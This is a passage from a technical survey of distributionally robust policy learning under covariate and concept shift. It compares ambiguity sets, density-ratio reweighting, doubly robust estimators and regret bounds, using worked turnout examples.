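Duchi and colleagues consider using either repeated outcomes for the same context or a smoothness assumption. Repeated outcomes allow each context's mean to be estimated directly. Several annotators can label the same sentence, but a patient cannot receive the same treatment twice under identical conditions. Under the smoothness assumption, they limit how much the weights of two records can differ based on the distance between their contexts. The worst case then cannot put more weight on one person with a bad outcome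 without also putting more on similar people who fared better. If the limit is too loose, the estimator becomes the joint estimator again.

Mo and colleagues instead estimate the treatment effect as a function of the context before computing the worst case. The noise then affects the result only through errors in that estimate, so the method needs a flexible model that keeps those errors small.

Mandal states a covariate-only objective in terms of the same function, $\tau(x)$, but the algorithm finds the worst-case weights on individual scores rather than directly on an estimate of $\tau(x)$. Each record's score is the doubly robust score for treatment minus the one for no treatment. If the models are exact, this score averages to $\tau(x)$ in each context, but it still contains the person's own random outcome, which is made larger by dividing by the propensity.

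This can lead to the wrong policy. For example, suppose a letter raises turnout from 45 to 55 per cent among nine-tenths of voters and lowers it from 80 to 20 per cent among the rest. A fair coin decided who got a letter in the log, both models are exact, and no two people have identical contexts. The campaign must write to everyone or to no one. Each score is then 1 for people who got a letter and voted or got none and stayed at home, and −1 for everyone else. At a KL radius of 0.2, the values of Mandal's objective in a very large log are as follows.

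| Policy | Ordinary gain | Worst case over contexts | Worst case over individual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to everyone | 0.03 | −0.13 | −0.58 |
| Write to no one | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.64 |

Under the stated objective, writing to no one is better, because the group that the letter puts off could grow from 10 to 33 per cent of the population. But the algorithm selects the policy of writing to everyone. With only two possible scores, it ranks policies exactly as ordinary learning does, so it no longer protects against covariate shift. The loss of 0.03 remains no matter how much data is logged.

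Mandal's regret bound implies that such a loss should vanish. The proof treats the dual computed from individual scores as equal to a worst case over contexts alone. The two are equal only when scores do not vary within a context, and neither double robustness nor better models remove that variation. Mandal's group version avoids this problem by averaging the scores within each named group before computing the worst mix of groups. In the example, it would reproduce the middle column if the analyst knew which voters belonged to the small group.

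### Choosing between the sets

The main argument for the joint ball is that the analyst may not know where a change will come from. The values over the narrower sets also depend on which variables the log records. In the coin example, suppose an unrecorded variable, such as occupation, decides each outcome, so that people in half the occupations always succeed and the rest always fail. Adding occupation to the context turns the second test case into the first. The covariate-only value falls from 0.5 to 0.195 and the concept-only value rises from 0.195 to 0.5, while the joint value stays at 0.195, although the population is the same.

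Duchi and colleagues warn that a fixed $P_{Y\mid X}$ may be too optimistic for this reason. They consider it reasonable when annotators produce the label from the recorded context, as in many machine-learning datasets. But when reoffending is predicted from the type of crime, income and location may differ between groups and affect the outcome without appearing in the data. Mandal's experiment illustrates how easily a shift can be misclassified. The objective assumes a covariate-only set, but the effect of education on the benefit of job training is reversed between the training and test counties, which is a concept shift outside that set.

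The argument for structured ambiguity sets is that the joint ball protects against changes that the analyst can rule out or correct for with density ratios. Wang and colleagues call the joint ball "unnecessarily conservative" when the source of the shift is known.

How much a narrower set reduces the worst-case loss depends on how well the context predicts the reward. By Lam's expansion for small radii, the loss in each set is roughly proportional to a standard deviation. For the joint ball, this is the standard deviation of the reward over the whole population. For the covariate-only set, it is the standard deviation of the mean rewards $\mu_\pi(X)$, and for the concept-only set, it is the average standard deviation within a context. For the young and old voters, these are 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44. Assuming that only outcomes at a given age can change barely reduces the loss, because age is a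 poor predictor of who votes. Assuming that these outcomes cannot change removes most of the loss, but that assumption cannot be checked with a log from the old environment.

If the spread of rewards is the same in every context, the concept-only set reduces the loss, compared with the joint ball, by about 5 per cent when context explains a tenth of the variance in rewards and by 29 per cent when it explains half. An analyst can estimate the share of variance explained by context from the log before deciding whether to accept the narrower set's additional assumption.

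Duchi and colleagues point out that an ambiguity set can also let only part of the context shift. For example, to guard against a new mix of cities, one can let the distribution of cities change and hold the distribution of everything else given the city fixed. This often makes the noise problem easier, since each city has many records for estimating a mean.

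## Density-ratio reweighting compared with worst-case learning

A worst-case method treats the new environment as unknown except for its distance from the old one. If the analyst already has contexts from the new population, such as a list of its registered voters, and outcomes depend on contexts in the same way as before, the analyst can use density ratios to estimate a policy's value there without considering a worst case.

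### Weighting the log to match a new population

Let $p(x)$ be the density of contexts behind the log and $q(x)$ their density in the new population, called the target. The covariate density ratio is

$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

It is the ratio $L=dQ/dP$ of the earlier sections when only the contexts change. We write propensity weights out in full here, so that $w$ always means this ratio. With $\mu_\pi(x)$ again the mean reward of the policy's action in context $x$, the value in the target population is

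$$\mathbb E_Q\big[Y(\pi(X))\big]=\sum_x q(x)\,\mu_\pi(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,w(x)\,\mu_\pi(x)=\mathbb E_P\left[w(X)\,\frac{\mathbf 1\{\pi(X)=A\}}{\pi_0(A\mid X)}\,Y\right].$$

The first equality assumes covariate shift, because it uses the old $\mu_\pi$ for the new population. The second requires $p(x)>0$ wherever $q(x)>0$. The third applies the propensity identity within each context. The weight on each logged record is therefore the product of two weights, one for the change of policy and one for the change of population.

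Suppose that 80 per cent of the voters in the old city vote regularly and 20 per cent vote occasionally. The campaign flipped a coin to decide whether each voter got the neighbours letter or the civic-duty letter. After the neighbours letter, 70 per cent of regular voters and 30 per cent of occasional voters turn out, so sending it to everyone has a value of $0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.3=0.62$. In the new city only 40 per cent of voters are regular. The ratio is $0.4/0.8=0.5$ for regular voters and $0.6/0.2=3$ for occasional ones, and the reweighted value is

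$$0.8\times0.5\times0.7+0.2\times3\times0.3=0.46,$$

which is correct for the new city. Since each letter had a propensity of one half, a regular voter who received the neighbours letter has a total weight of 1 and an occasional voter who received it has a weight of 6.

### Estimating the ratio

The analyst rarely knows $w$. Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, point out that this is true even for a randomised trial, where the experimenter knows the probability of each treatment but not how the participants differ from the population that will be treated.

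One way to estimate the ratio is to pool the logged contexts with an equal number of target contexts and train a classifier to tell them apart. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a context came from the target list equal $w(x)$. Among occasional voters in the pool, for example, three come from the new city for every one from the old, so the odds are 3. Kato and colleagues instead fit the ratio by least squares. The squared error of a candidate $\hat w$ contains the unknown $w$, but expanding it gives

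$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_P\big[(\hat w-w)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_P\big[\hat w^2\big]-\mathbb E_Q\big[\hat w\big]+\text{constant},$$

because $\mathbb E_P[w\hat w]=\mathbb E_Q[\hat w]$. The analyst can compute the first average from the logged contexts and the second from the target contexts, without estimating either density.

Either method amounts to counting when there are only two kinds of voter. When there are dozens of continuous variables, the ratio is a function over a large space, and it is highest in the contexts with the fewest logged records. A context that occurs in the target but never in the log has no finite ratio. Kato and colleagues rule this out by assuming that $w$ has a finite upper bound. Using an f-divergence ball does not solve the problem, because the ball excludes distributions that contain such contexts.

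### The doubly robust version

Under covariate shift, the doubly robust score needs the ratio in its correction and the target contexts in its prediction. Let $\tilde X_1,\dots,\tilde X_m$ be contexts from the target population. The estimator of Kato and colleagues is, for a policy that picks one action per context,

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat w(X_i)\,\frac{\mathbf 1\{\pi(X_i)=A_i\}}{\hat\pi_0(A_i\mid X_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat\mu(X_i,A_i)\big)+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\hat\mu\big(\tilde X_j,\pi(\tilde X_j)\big).$$

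Suppose the outcome model ignores voting history and predicts a turnout of 0.62 for everyone, so its average over the new city is also 0.62. The model is 0.08 too low for regular voters and 0.32 too high for occasional ones. With exact weights, the correction averages $0.4\times0.08-0.6\times0.32=-0.16$, and the estimate is 0.46. If the correction used the propensities but left out $w$, it would average $0.8\times0.08-0.2\times0.32=0$, and the estimate would stay at 0.62. An exact outcome model gives 0.46 with any weights, because its errors average to zero in each context.

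The estimator tolerates error in either the outcome model or the product of the two weights, but not both. This protection is weaker than it is without a shift, when knowing the propensities is enough to guard against any error in the outcome model. With a shift, the estimate of $w$ must also be correct.

Kato and colleagues split the data into folds and score each fold with models fitted on the others, which prevents the models from overfitting the records they score. The estimate then behaves as if the models were exact, provided that the product of the two models' errors shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. It is enough for each error to shrink slightly faster than $n^{-1/4}$. This allows flexible methods such as random forests, whose errors usually shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$.

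They also derive the lowest variance that a well-behaved estimator can have in large samples:

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb E_P\left[\frac{w(X)^2\,\sigma_\pi^2(X)}{\pi_0(\pi(X)\mid X)}\right]+\frac1m\,\mathrm{Var}_Q\big(\mu_\pi(X)\big),$$

where $\sigma_\pi^2(x)$ is the variance of the reward within a context. Their estimator attains it. For the neighbours letter, the reward variance is 0.21 among both regular and occasional voters, so the bound is $0.84/n+0.0384/m$. With 1,000 logged records and a list of 100 voters from the new city, the standard error is 0.035. A list of 10,000 reduces it only to 0.029, because by then nearly all the uncertainty comes from the logged outcomes.

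Knowing the propensities or the old density $p$ exactly would not lower this bound. Using the known propensities can even raise the variance of a pure weighting estimator. When both context densities are estimated with kernels, the first term of that variance is $1.10/n$ with the true coin-flip probabilities and $0.84/n$ with fitted ones, because the fitted probabilities correct for chance imbalances in how the two letters were assigned. Kato and colleagues caution that using fitted probabilities requires stronger smoothness assumptions, which may fail in practice.

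The learned policy is the one with the highest estimated value. Its regret bound grows with the square root of the largest variance bound in the policy class, so if a shift doubles that variance bound, the same guarantee requires about twice as many records.

The experiments used classification datasets turned into logged data, with 800 items each. About 70 per cent of the items went into the log, and each item's chance of inclusion depended on its features. On a dataset of vehicle outlines, the doubly robust estimator had mean squared errors between 0.019 and 0.037 across three logging policies, compared with 0.233 to 0.576 for pure weighting with the same kind of ratio estimate. On satellite images, its errors were 0.096 to 0.154, and under each logging policy some other estimator did better. These errors are large for quantities between 0 and 1, since a squared error of 0.1 corresponds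 to being off by about 0.3.

The learned policies were more consistent. The doubly robust version earned the highest reward in every case. On satellite images, for example, it earned 0.723, against 0.658 for the outcome model alone and 0.423 for weighting alone. Every method in this comparison used the target contexts in some way, so the results do not measure how much reweighting improves on ignoring the shift.

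### How much of the log a reweighting leaves

Reweighting has a cost even when the ratio is exact. Suppose that the noise in the rewards has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every context. The noise in an unweighted average of $n$ records has variance $\sigma^2/n$. In the weighted average it has variance $\sigma^2\,\mathbb E_P[w^2]/n$, as if the log held only $n/\mathbb E_P[w^2]$ records. The *effective sample fraction* is therefore

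$$\frac{1}{\mathbb E_P[w(X)^2]}.$$

The fraction $1/\mathbb E_P[w^2]$ equals 1 when the distribution does not shift and falls as the weights become more uneven. In the voting example, $\mathbb E_P[w^2]=0.8\times0.25+0.2\times9=2$, so the fraction is one half. Without the shift, the first term of the variance bound would be $0.42/n$ instead of $0.84/n$.

Propensity weights also reduce the effective sample size, and this loss can compound with the loss from the context weights. Suppose the campaign had sent the neighbours letter to 80 per cent of regular voters but only 20 per cent of occasional ones. Either set of weights alone would leave an effective sample of half the original size. Together they would leave $1/\mathbb E_P[w^2/\pi_0]=1/9.25$, or 11 per cent, because occasional voters are more common in the new city and seldom got the letter.

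The effective sample fraction gives the chi-squared ball a concrete meaning. A density ratio averages 1, so $\mathbb E_P[(w-1)^2]=\mathbb E_P[w^2]-1$. With $f(t)=(t-1)^2/2$, the divergence is half of that, and

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)\le\delta\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\frac{1}{\mathbb E_P[w^2]}\ge\frac{1}{1+2\delta}.$$

A chi-squared ball is exactly the set of reweightings that leave at least a given fraction of the sample. For a lowest fraction $\phi$, and as long as no weight has to be negative, the earlier mean-minus-standard-deviation formula for the worst-case value becomes

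$$\text{mean}-\text{standard deviation}\times\sqrt{1/\phi-1}.$$

The standard deviation is 0.16 for the covariate-only set, computed over the context means, and 0.485 for the joint set, computed over the individual outcomes.

| Lowest sample fraction allowed | Chi-squared radius | Covariate-only value | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.056 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

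An analyst can protect against every shift that would leave an effective sample size of at least half the log. These are exactly the shifts for which reweighting the log would still give a tolerably precise estimate, if the analyst knew which one had occurred. But this range is based only on the log's precision, so it gives no reason to think that the shift to the new city falls within it.

A KL ball puts no such floor on the effective sample fraction. Suppose a group making up one voter in 10,000 grows to 2 per cent of the population. The KL divergence is only 0.086, but each member of the group gets a weight of 200 and the effective sample fraction drops to 0.20. With still rarer groups, the fraction can approach zero within the same KL radius.

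### The same shift inside a joint ball

Now suppose that the analyst uses a joint KL ball instead of reweighting and happens to choose the smallest radius that contains the new city. That radius is

$$0.4\log0.5+0.6\log3\approx0.382,$$

and the worst-case turnout after the neighbours letter is about 0.19, compared with the true 0.46.

The ball has to be this large to cover the change in the mix of voters, but its worst case is again mostly concept shift. In that worst case, the share of occasional voters rises from 20 to 32 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in the new city, while turnout falls from 70 to 26 per cent among regular voters and from 30 to 6 per cent among occasional ones. A covariate-only ball of the same radius would give a worst-case value of 0.46, because with two kinds of voter the new city has the worst mix in the ball. With more kinds of voter, a covariate-only ball would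 usually contain worse mixes than the real one, so its worst-case value would be lower than the reweighted estimate.

### When outcomes change as well

Suppose the letter is also less effective in the new city, so that only 50 per cent of regular voters turn out. The true value is then $0.4\times0.5+0.6\times0.3=0.38$. Reweighting still gives 0.46, because the log and the list of voters are unchanged, and any calculation based on these two sources must give the same answer in both cases. More data of either kind would only make the analyst more confident of the wrong number. The joint bound of 0.19 is still below the true value, but by luck, because the new distribution has a divergence of 0.417 from the old one and so lies outside the ball.

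Wang and colleagues outline a hybrid for this situation in an appendix. It corrects the part of the shift that the analyst can see and takes a worst case over the rest:

$$\mathbb E_{X\sim Q_X}\Big[\;\inf_{\mathrm{KL}(Q_{Y\mid X}\|P_{Y\mid X})\le\delta}\mathbb E_{Q_{Y\mid X}}\big[Y(\pi(X))\mid X\big]\Big].$$

This is the concept-only value from the previous section, averaged over the target contexts instead of the logged ones. It is also the worst-case value over a factored set that is centred on the target population and allows no further shift in the contexts.

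The worst case within a context does not depend on how common the context is, so the analyst can still find it from the log. For each action, the analyst fits the two dual functions $\alpha(x)$ and $\eta(x)$ as before and uses them to turn each logged reward into a dual loss. The analyst then applies the doubly robust estimator above with this loss in place of the reward, using a model to predict the average loss in the target contexts, correcting the predictions with logged records weighted by $\hat w/\hat\pi_0$, and changing the sign to get the robust value. Wang and colleagues show that the regret of the learned policy still shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ if $w$ is bounded and the models are accurate enough. Their experiments keep the distribution of contexts fixed, so they do not test the hybrid.

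In the example, a fall from 70 to 50 per cent has a conditional divergence of

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.7}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.3}\approx0.087.$$

With this radius, the worst-case turnout is 0.50 among regular voters and 0.124 among occasional ones, so the hybrid value is $0.4\times0.50+0.6\times0.124\approx0.27$. This is below the true 0.38 because the method also guards against a drop in turnout among occasional voters, which did not occur. If the analyst had known that only regular voters might change, the worst case would have been exactly 0.38.

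These figures show how well each method predicts a policy's value. To see which policy each method picks, suppose the civic-duty letter produces 60 per cent turnout among regular voters and 50 per cent among occasional ones, and the campaign must send everyone the same letter.

| Method | Neighbours letter | Civic-duty letter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value in the old city | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Joint KL ball, radius 0.382 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
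| Reweighting to the new city | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Hybrid, conditional radius 0.087 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

Worst-case learning over the joint ball selects the letter that does worse in the new city, even though the ball contains that city's distribution. With 0/1 rewards, as before, it ranks policies in the same order as ordinary learning. Reweighting and the hybrid both select the civic-duty letter. If the campaign could choose a letter for each voter, the best policy would be the same in both cities.

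### Using the ratio to fit the reward model

The estimator of Kato and colleagues uses $w$ to correct the outcome model but does not specify how to fit that model. In *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, Guo, Liu, Yue and Liu aim to evaluate a given policy when both the policy and the population change. They object that the weights used by Kato and colleagues can have high variance and that a model fitted to the log may predict poorly for the target population, so they use the ratio in fitting the model.

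Their method, *robust regression*, sets up a game over the distribution of rewards given context and action. A predictor tries to minimise its log loss on the target population, relative to a default guess called the base distribution. An adversary chooses the rewards that maximise this loss. The adversary must, however, reproduce certain averages in the log to within a small tolerance, namely the average squared reward and the average product of the reward with each feature. If the base distribution is normal with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, the solution is normal too, and we can write its mean as

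$$\hat\mu(x,a)=\frac{b\,c(x,a)\,m(x,a)+\mu_0/\sigma_0^2}{b\,c(x,a)+1/\sigma_0^2},\qquad c(x,a)=\frac{p(x)\,\pi_0(a\mid x)}{q(x)\,\pi(a\mid x)}.$$

Here $m$ is a linear function of the features, and the method learns both $m$ and the constant $b$ from the log. The ratio $c$ is the inverse of the usual weight, so it is large where the log covers the target well, and the prediction there follows the data. Where the log has almost no data, $c$ is near zero and the prediction returns to $\mu_0$. An ordinary weighting estimator instead puts very large weights on the few records it has there.

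Guo and colleagues prove a bound on the squared prediction error that reflects this. The part of the target population that the log covers contributes an error that depends on the fit, and the rest contributes at most the error of the base guess. The total therefore stays bounded even if overlap fails, which is an advantage over reweighting. But this robustness differs from that of a worst-case value, because the method gives no lower bound on the value of a policy. If $\mu_0$ is 0.6 and the true success rate in an uncovered context is 0.2, the prediction is far too optimistic. The method also protects against covariate shift only, because it assumes that rewards depend on context and action as before.

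As printed, their formula for the policy value also has a problem, because it averages the predictions over the logged contexts instead of the target ones. With exact predictions for the neighbours letter, it would give 0.62, the value in the old city. Their doubly robust version would not fix this, because exact predictions leave no errors to correct. The description of their experiments contains the same step. Averaging over target contexts, as Kato and colleagues do, would fix the formula. Unless the code already does this, the results under context shift understate what a correct version could achieve.

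The experiments used nine classification datasets turned into logged data, with a reward of 1 for the right class. Guo and colleagues tested 360 combinations of logging policy and target policy without context shift. In 1,260 others, they also shifted the logged contexts, either by sampling them from a narrow part of the data or by making one class up to 15 times as likely. They compared families of three estimators, each family built on one reward model, and scored each family by its member with the lowest squared error. They also included a single weighting estimator as a further baseline.

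Without context shift, the robust regression family was best in 334 of the 360 conditions when the logging policy was known and in 327 when it had to be estimated. With context shift there were two versions. The ratio in one covered only the change of policy, and the ratio in the other also covered the context shift.

| Best under context shift (1,260 conditions) | Ratio known | Ratio estimated |
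|---|---|---|
| Robust regression, both changes | 607 | 161 |
| Robust regression, policy change only | 372 | 690 |
| Ordinary reward model | 148 | 265 |
| Robust regression with the ratio set to 1 | 93 | 84 |
| Weighting alone | 40 | 60 |

The 72 per cent in the abstract pools the two columns and counts both versions as wins. The share is 78 per cent with known ratios and 68 per cent with estimated ones. An analyst would see less of this advantage, since picking the best member of a family requires knowing the true value. The tests also favoured the base guess. Its mean was 0.6, and several target policies picked the right class with a fixed probability of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, so falling back on it added little error for most of them.

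The second column is more useful for choosing between methods. When the analyst had to estimate the ratio, the version that ignored the shift in contexts won more than four times as often as the one that accounted for it. A separate comparison of weighting estimators also found that accounting for the shift can hurt. When the logged contexts came from a narrow part of the data, adding the context ratio to the propensity weights made the estimate worse in 870 of 1,260 cases for one target policy and 945 for another. When one class was just more common, adding the ratio helped in 856 and 1,020 cases. Guo and colleagues attribute the worse results to ratios that are hard to estimate, but their results table is for known ratios. The more likely cause is the variance of the weights, since weighting can shrink the effective sample enough to add more error than it removes by reducing bias.

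They also included the worst-case estimator of Si and colleagues, which had much larger errors than robust regression. We can learn little from that comparison, because a worst-case value is supposed to lie below the true value. In the voting example, the joint ball's value of 0.19 would count as a large error against 0.46, although it is a valid lower bound.

### Which method the available information justifies

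Reweighting, preferably in its doubly robust form, is the right choice when the analyst has target contexts and good reason to think that outcomes are stable. A drug with a well-understood mechanism, used in a hospital that records everything relevant to its effect, might qualify. The analyst should first compute the effective sample fraction. If it is very small, robust regression or a plain outcome model averaged over the target contexts may be more accurate. The strongest objection to reweighting is that the analyst cannot test the assumption of stable outcomes with the available data. A confidence interval around 0.46 covers only sampling error, and it would be equally narrow if the true value were 0.38.

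When we have target contexts but doubt the outcomes, the hybrid fits better than a joint ball, but its conditional radius is hard to choose. The value of 0.087 worked above because we chose it knowing the answer. If turnout among regular voters had fallen to 20 per cent instead of 50, the true value would have been 0.26, below the supposed lower bound of 0.27. The hybrid also inherits every error in $\hat w$ and ignores uncertainty in the estimated mix of contexts.

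Even a small pilot in the target population can reveal changes in how people respond, which a list of contexts cannot show. To distinguish a turnout of 50 per cent from the expected 70 among regular voters, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detection, the campaign needs to send the neighbours letter to about 44 of them, which takes a pilot of about 110 voters from the new city. The result can then replace the old turnout figure or help set the radius of the hybrid. But the pilot only covers the actions it tries, and if there are many contexts, it yields few outcomes in each. With five outcomes in a context where the success rate is still 70 per cent, sampling noise alone produces an average measured KL divergence of about 0.12, more than the real drift in the example. A pilot large enough to measure drift for every action in every context would be nearly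 large enough to learn the new policy from directly.

When neither contexts nor outcomes from the target population are available, reweighting is impossible, and worst-case learning is the only one of these methods that addresses the shift. However, the log doesn't show how far the new environment will be from the old one, so it can't be used to set the radius. Even the correct radius can leave the decision unchanged. With it, the campaign would still have sent the neighbours letter and lost 8 percentage points of turnout.

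## Estimators and regret bounds

The analyst has to estimate a policy's robust value from the log, and errors in the estimate can lead to choosing the wrong policy. The theory covers how precisely $n$ records determine the robust value of one policy and how far the learned policy can fall short of the robust optimum. The simplest case is the joint KL ball with known propensities.

### The robust value of a single policy

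Blanchet and colleagues replace the average exponential in the KL dual with a self-normalised average over the log. With $w_i$ again denoting the propensity weight of record $i$, the estimator is

$$\hat V_\delta(\pi)=\sup_{\alpha\ge0}\big\{-\alpha\log\hat W(\pi,\alpha)-\alpha\delta\big\},\qquad \hat W(\pi,\alpha)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e^{-Y_i/\alpha}}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

They find the best $\alpha$ by Newton's method, which uses the first two derivatives of the function in braces. Both have a simple meaning. Tilt the weighted log by giving record $i$ a mass proportional to $w_ie^{-Y_i/\alpha}$. Let $\mathrm{KL}_\alpha$ be the divergence of the tilted log from the weighted one, and $\mathrm{Var}_\alpha$ the variance of the reward under the tilted masses. The first derivative is $\mathrm{KL}_\alpha-\delta$ and the second is $-\mathrm{Var}_\alpha/\alpha^3$, so each update is

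$$\alpha\;\leftarrow\;\alpha+\frac{\alpha^3\,(\mathrm{KL}_\alpha-\delta)}{\mathrm{Var}_\alpha}.$$

If the tilted log lies outside the ball, $\alpha$ rises and the tilt becomes gentler. (The derivatives that Blanchet and colleagues print lack a division by $n$ in each sum over records, so code based on them needs a correction.)

In the six-record example with a radius of 0.2, starting from $\alpha=1$ gives successive updates of 0.498, 0.628, 0.701, 0.717 and 0.718. At $\alpha=0.718$, the robust value is the 0.60 found earlier. But starting from $\alpha=2$ gives a first update of −6.6, which is meaningless. Blanchet and colleagues claim fast convergence only from a starting point close enough to the optimum. Bisection is slower but safe, because $\mathrm{KL}_\alpha$ falls as $\alpha$ rises and the best $\alpha$ never exceeds $M/\delta$, where $M$ is the largest possible reward.

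For a fixed policy, the error of the estimate shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Blanchet and colleagues prove a central limit theorem: $\sqrt n$ times the error approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

$$\sigma^2=(\alpha^*)^2\;\mathbb E_P\left[\frac{(L^*-1)^2}{\pi_0(\pi(X)\mid X)}\right],$$

where $\alpha^*$ is the optimal multiplier and $L^*$ the worst-case density ratio. Low propensities therefore do the most damage among people whose worst-case weight is far from 1. If $\alpha^*$ is zero, the error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

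Suppose a letter produces a turnout of 30 per cent and the campaign sent it to a random ninth of voters. At a radius of 0.2, the robust value of sending it to everyone is 0.050. With 10,000 records, the standard error is 0.0078, compared with 0.0137 for the ordinary value. The robust estimate has the smaller error because, near 30 per cent, the worst-case turnout changes by only 0.57 points for each point of ordinary turnout. As a percentage of the value being estimated, however, the robust error is larger, at 16 per cent compared with 5 per cent. The one-sided 95 per cent lower confidence bound on the robust value is 0.037, which allows for both shift and sampling error. This bound holds only for a policy fixed in advance, because of the optimizer's curse.

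### Searching over policies

The alternating search of Blanchet and colleagues first finds the policy with the smallest $\hat W(\pi,\alpha)$ for the current $\alpha$, then finds the best $\alpha$ for that policy. Neither step lowers the estimated robust value, but the search can stop at a local optimum, where improving the estimate requires changing the policy and $\alpha$ together. Suppose everyone must get the same action, the radius $\delta$ is 0.1, action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and action B always gives 0.45. The robust values are 0.378 for A and 0.45 for B. With a very large log and a start at $\alpha=1$, $\hat W$ is 0.621 for A and 0.638 for B, so the first step picks A. The best $\alpha$ for A is 1.11, where $\hat W$ is 0.644 for A and 0.667 for B, so the search picks A again and stops, even though B has the higher robust value. At that $\alpha$, the dual subtracts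 $\alpha\delta=0.111$ from B's certain reward, although no shift in the ball can reduce that reward. Starting from $\alpha=0.3$ leads to B.

Starting from several points makes such failures less likely. Since $\alpha$ is one number in a known interval, an analyst can also run the first step on a grid of values and keep the best pair. The first step is still difficult because it searches over all policies in the class. For decision trees, Blanchet and colleagues use a greedy method, which finds the best single split, divides the data there, and repeats the search in each part. For linear rules, they replace the yes-or-no match between policy and record with a smooth approximation and use gradient descent. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best policy. To save time, they also make only one Newton update per round. This removes the guarantee that the estimate never falls, but they report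 that one update is often sufficient in their simulations.

### Robust regret and the size of a policy class

Robust regret is the gap between the best robust value in the policy class and the robust value of the learned policy. It measures how much the decision maker loses by having only a finite log. Because it compares the learned policy only with others in the class, a poor policy can have zero regret if the class contains nothing better.

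Suppose a search finds the policy with the highest estimate, and no estimate in the class is off by more than $e$. The estimate for the best policy is at most $e$ too low and the estimate for the chosen policy is at most $e$ too high, so the regret is at most $2e$. A regret bound therefore needs a limit on the largest error over the class, and that error grows with the number of substantially different policies. The bounds below also assume that the search finds the policy with the highest estimate, so they do not cover a policy that is only a local optimum.

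The *entropy integral* $\kappa(\Pi)$ measures that number. Define the distance between two policies as the share of a given set of contexts on which they choose different actions. Let $N(\epsilon)$ be the number of policies needed so that every policy in the class is within distance $\epsilon$ of one of them, for the most demanding set of contexts. Then

$$\kappa(\Pi)=\int_0^1\sqrt{\log N(\epsilon^2)}\;d\epsilon.$$

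Policies that almost always agree barely add to $\kappa$. For a finite class, $\kappa$ is at most the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies, which is 2.6 for a thousand policies and 3.7 for a million. Infinite classes can also have a finite $\kappa$. For the voters' decision trees, with ten characteristics, five actions and two levels of questions, the bound that Blanchet and colleagues cite is about 10.

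### Upper and lower bounds for the joint ball

Let $\underline\pi$ be the lowest propensity and let $b$ be a lower bound on the density of the reward in every context and for every action. For continuous rewards, Blanchet and colleagues show that with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ the robust regret is at most

$$\frac{4}{b\,\underline\pi\,\sqrt n}\Big(24(\sqrt2+1)\,\kappa(\Pi)+\sqrt{2\log(2/\varepsilon)}+C\Big),$$

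where $C$ is a fixed constant. The radius does not appear. The reason lies in how the proof compares the estimated distribution of $Y(\pi(X))$ with the true one.

1. Changing every reward by at most $c$ changes the worst-case average by at most $c$, whatever the radius.
2. Matching the two distributions quantile by quantile turns one into the other, and the largest gap between quantiles serves as $c$.
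3. The weighted log estimates the probability of a reward below any given level, with an error of order $\kappa/(\underline\pi\sqrt n)$ over all policies at once.
4. Where the density is at least $b$, an error of $e$ in that probability moves a quantile by at most $e/b$.

Discrete rewards have jumps in their quantiles, so the proof measures the difference in probabilities directly. In this case, the constant $b$ is the smallest probability of any possible reward. The size of $b$ matters because the worst case magnifies rare bad outcomes. At a radius of 0.2, a policy that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time has a worst-case success rate of 93.7 per cent, while one that succeeds 99.8 per cent of the time has a worst-case rate of 92.5 per cent, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points grows to 1.2.

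The bound gives a rate but no useful number for a real log. For the voters without letter costs, the lowest propensity is a ninth. Even if everyone votes with probability one half, which gives the most favourable $b$, the version for discrete rewards requires about 2.1 billion records before it applies. At that size it guarantees only that the regret is at most 1, which is always true when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

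No method can improve on the rate itself without further assumptions. For two actions, a radius of at most 0.226 and $n\ge\kappa^2$, Blanchet and colleagues show that every learning method has, for some distribution behind the log, an expected robust regret of at least

$$\frac{M\,\kappa(\Pi)}{100\sqrt n}.$$

If two actions differ in success rate by much less than $1/\sqrt n$, logs of $n$ records look nearly the same whichever action is better, so no method can reliably choose between them. The upper and lower bounds agree in their dependence on $n$, $\kappa$ and $M$, but the lower bound contains neither $\underline\pi$ nor $b$. Even with two actions logged equally often and fair-coin rewards, the $\kappa$ terms in the two bounds differ by a factor of about 90,000.

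Statisticians call such a rate *minimax*, which is easily confused with the max-min objective. The objective takes the worst case over the deployment distributions in the ball, while the rate takes it over the distributions that might have produced the log. A method can learn the robust optimum at the best possible rate and still perform badly in deployment because the analyst chose the wrong radius.

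### When the propensities are unknown

Hospital records rarely include the probability that a doctor would have chosen each drug. An analyst can estimate these propensities and use them in the estimator above, but flexible estimates often converge more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, and their error carries over to the estimated robust value. The doubly robust method of Kallus and colleagues, introduced earlier, is less sensitive to this error because it adds an outcome model.

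The complication is what the model has to predict. The dual averages exponentials of the reward, so the relevant function is

$$m_0(x,a;\alpha)=\mathbb E_P\big[e^{-Y(a)/\alpha}\mid X=x\big],$$

which changes with $\alpha$. The best $\alpha$ is unknown until the analyst has estimated the dual, and estimating the dual at every $\alpha$ would take a separate regression for each. With 0/1 rewards the problem disappears, because $m_0=1-\mu+\mu e^{-1/\alpha}$ and one model of the success rate $\mu$ serves every $\alpha$. For other rewards, Kallus and colleagues use *localisation*, which Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing*, extend to prices. For one policy and a finite set of actions, it works as follows.

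1. Use part of the log to get a first guess $\alpha_0$.
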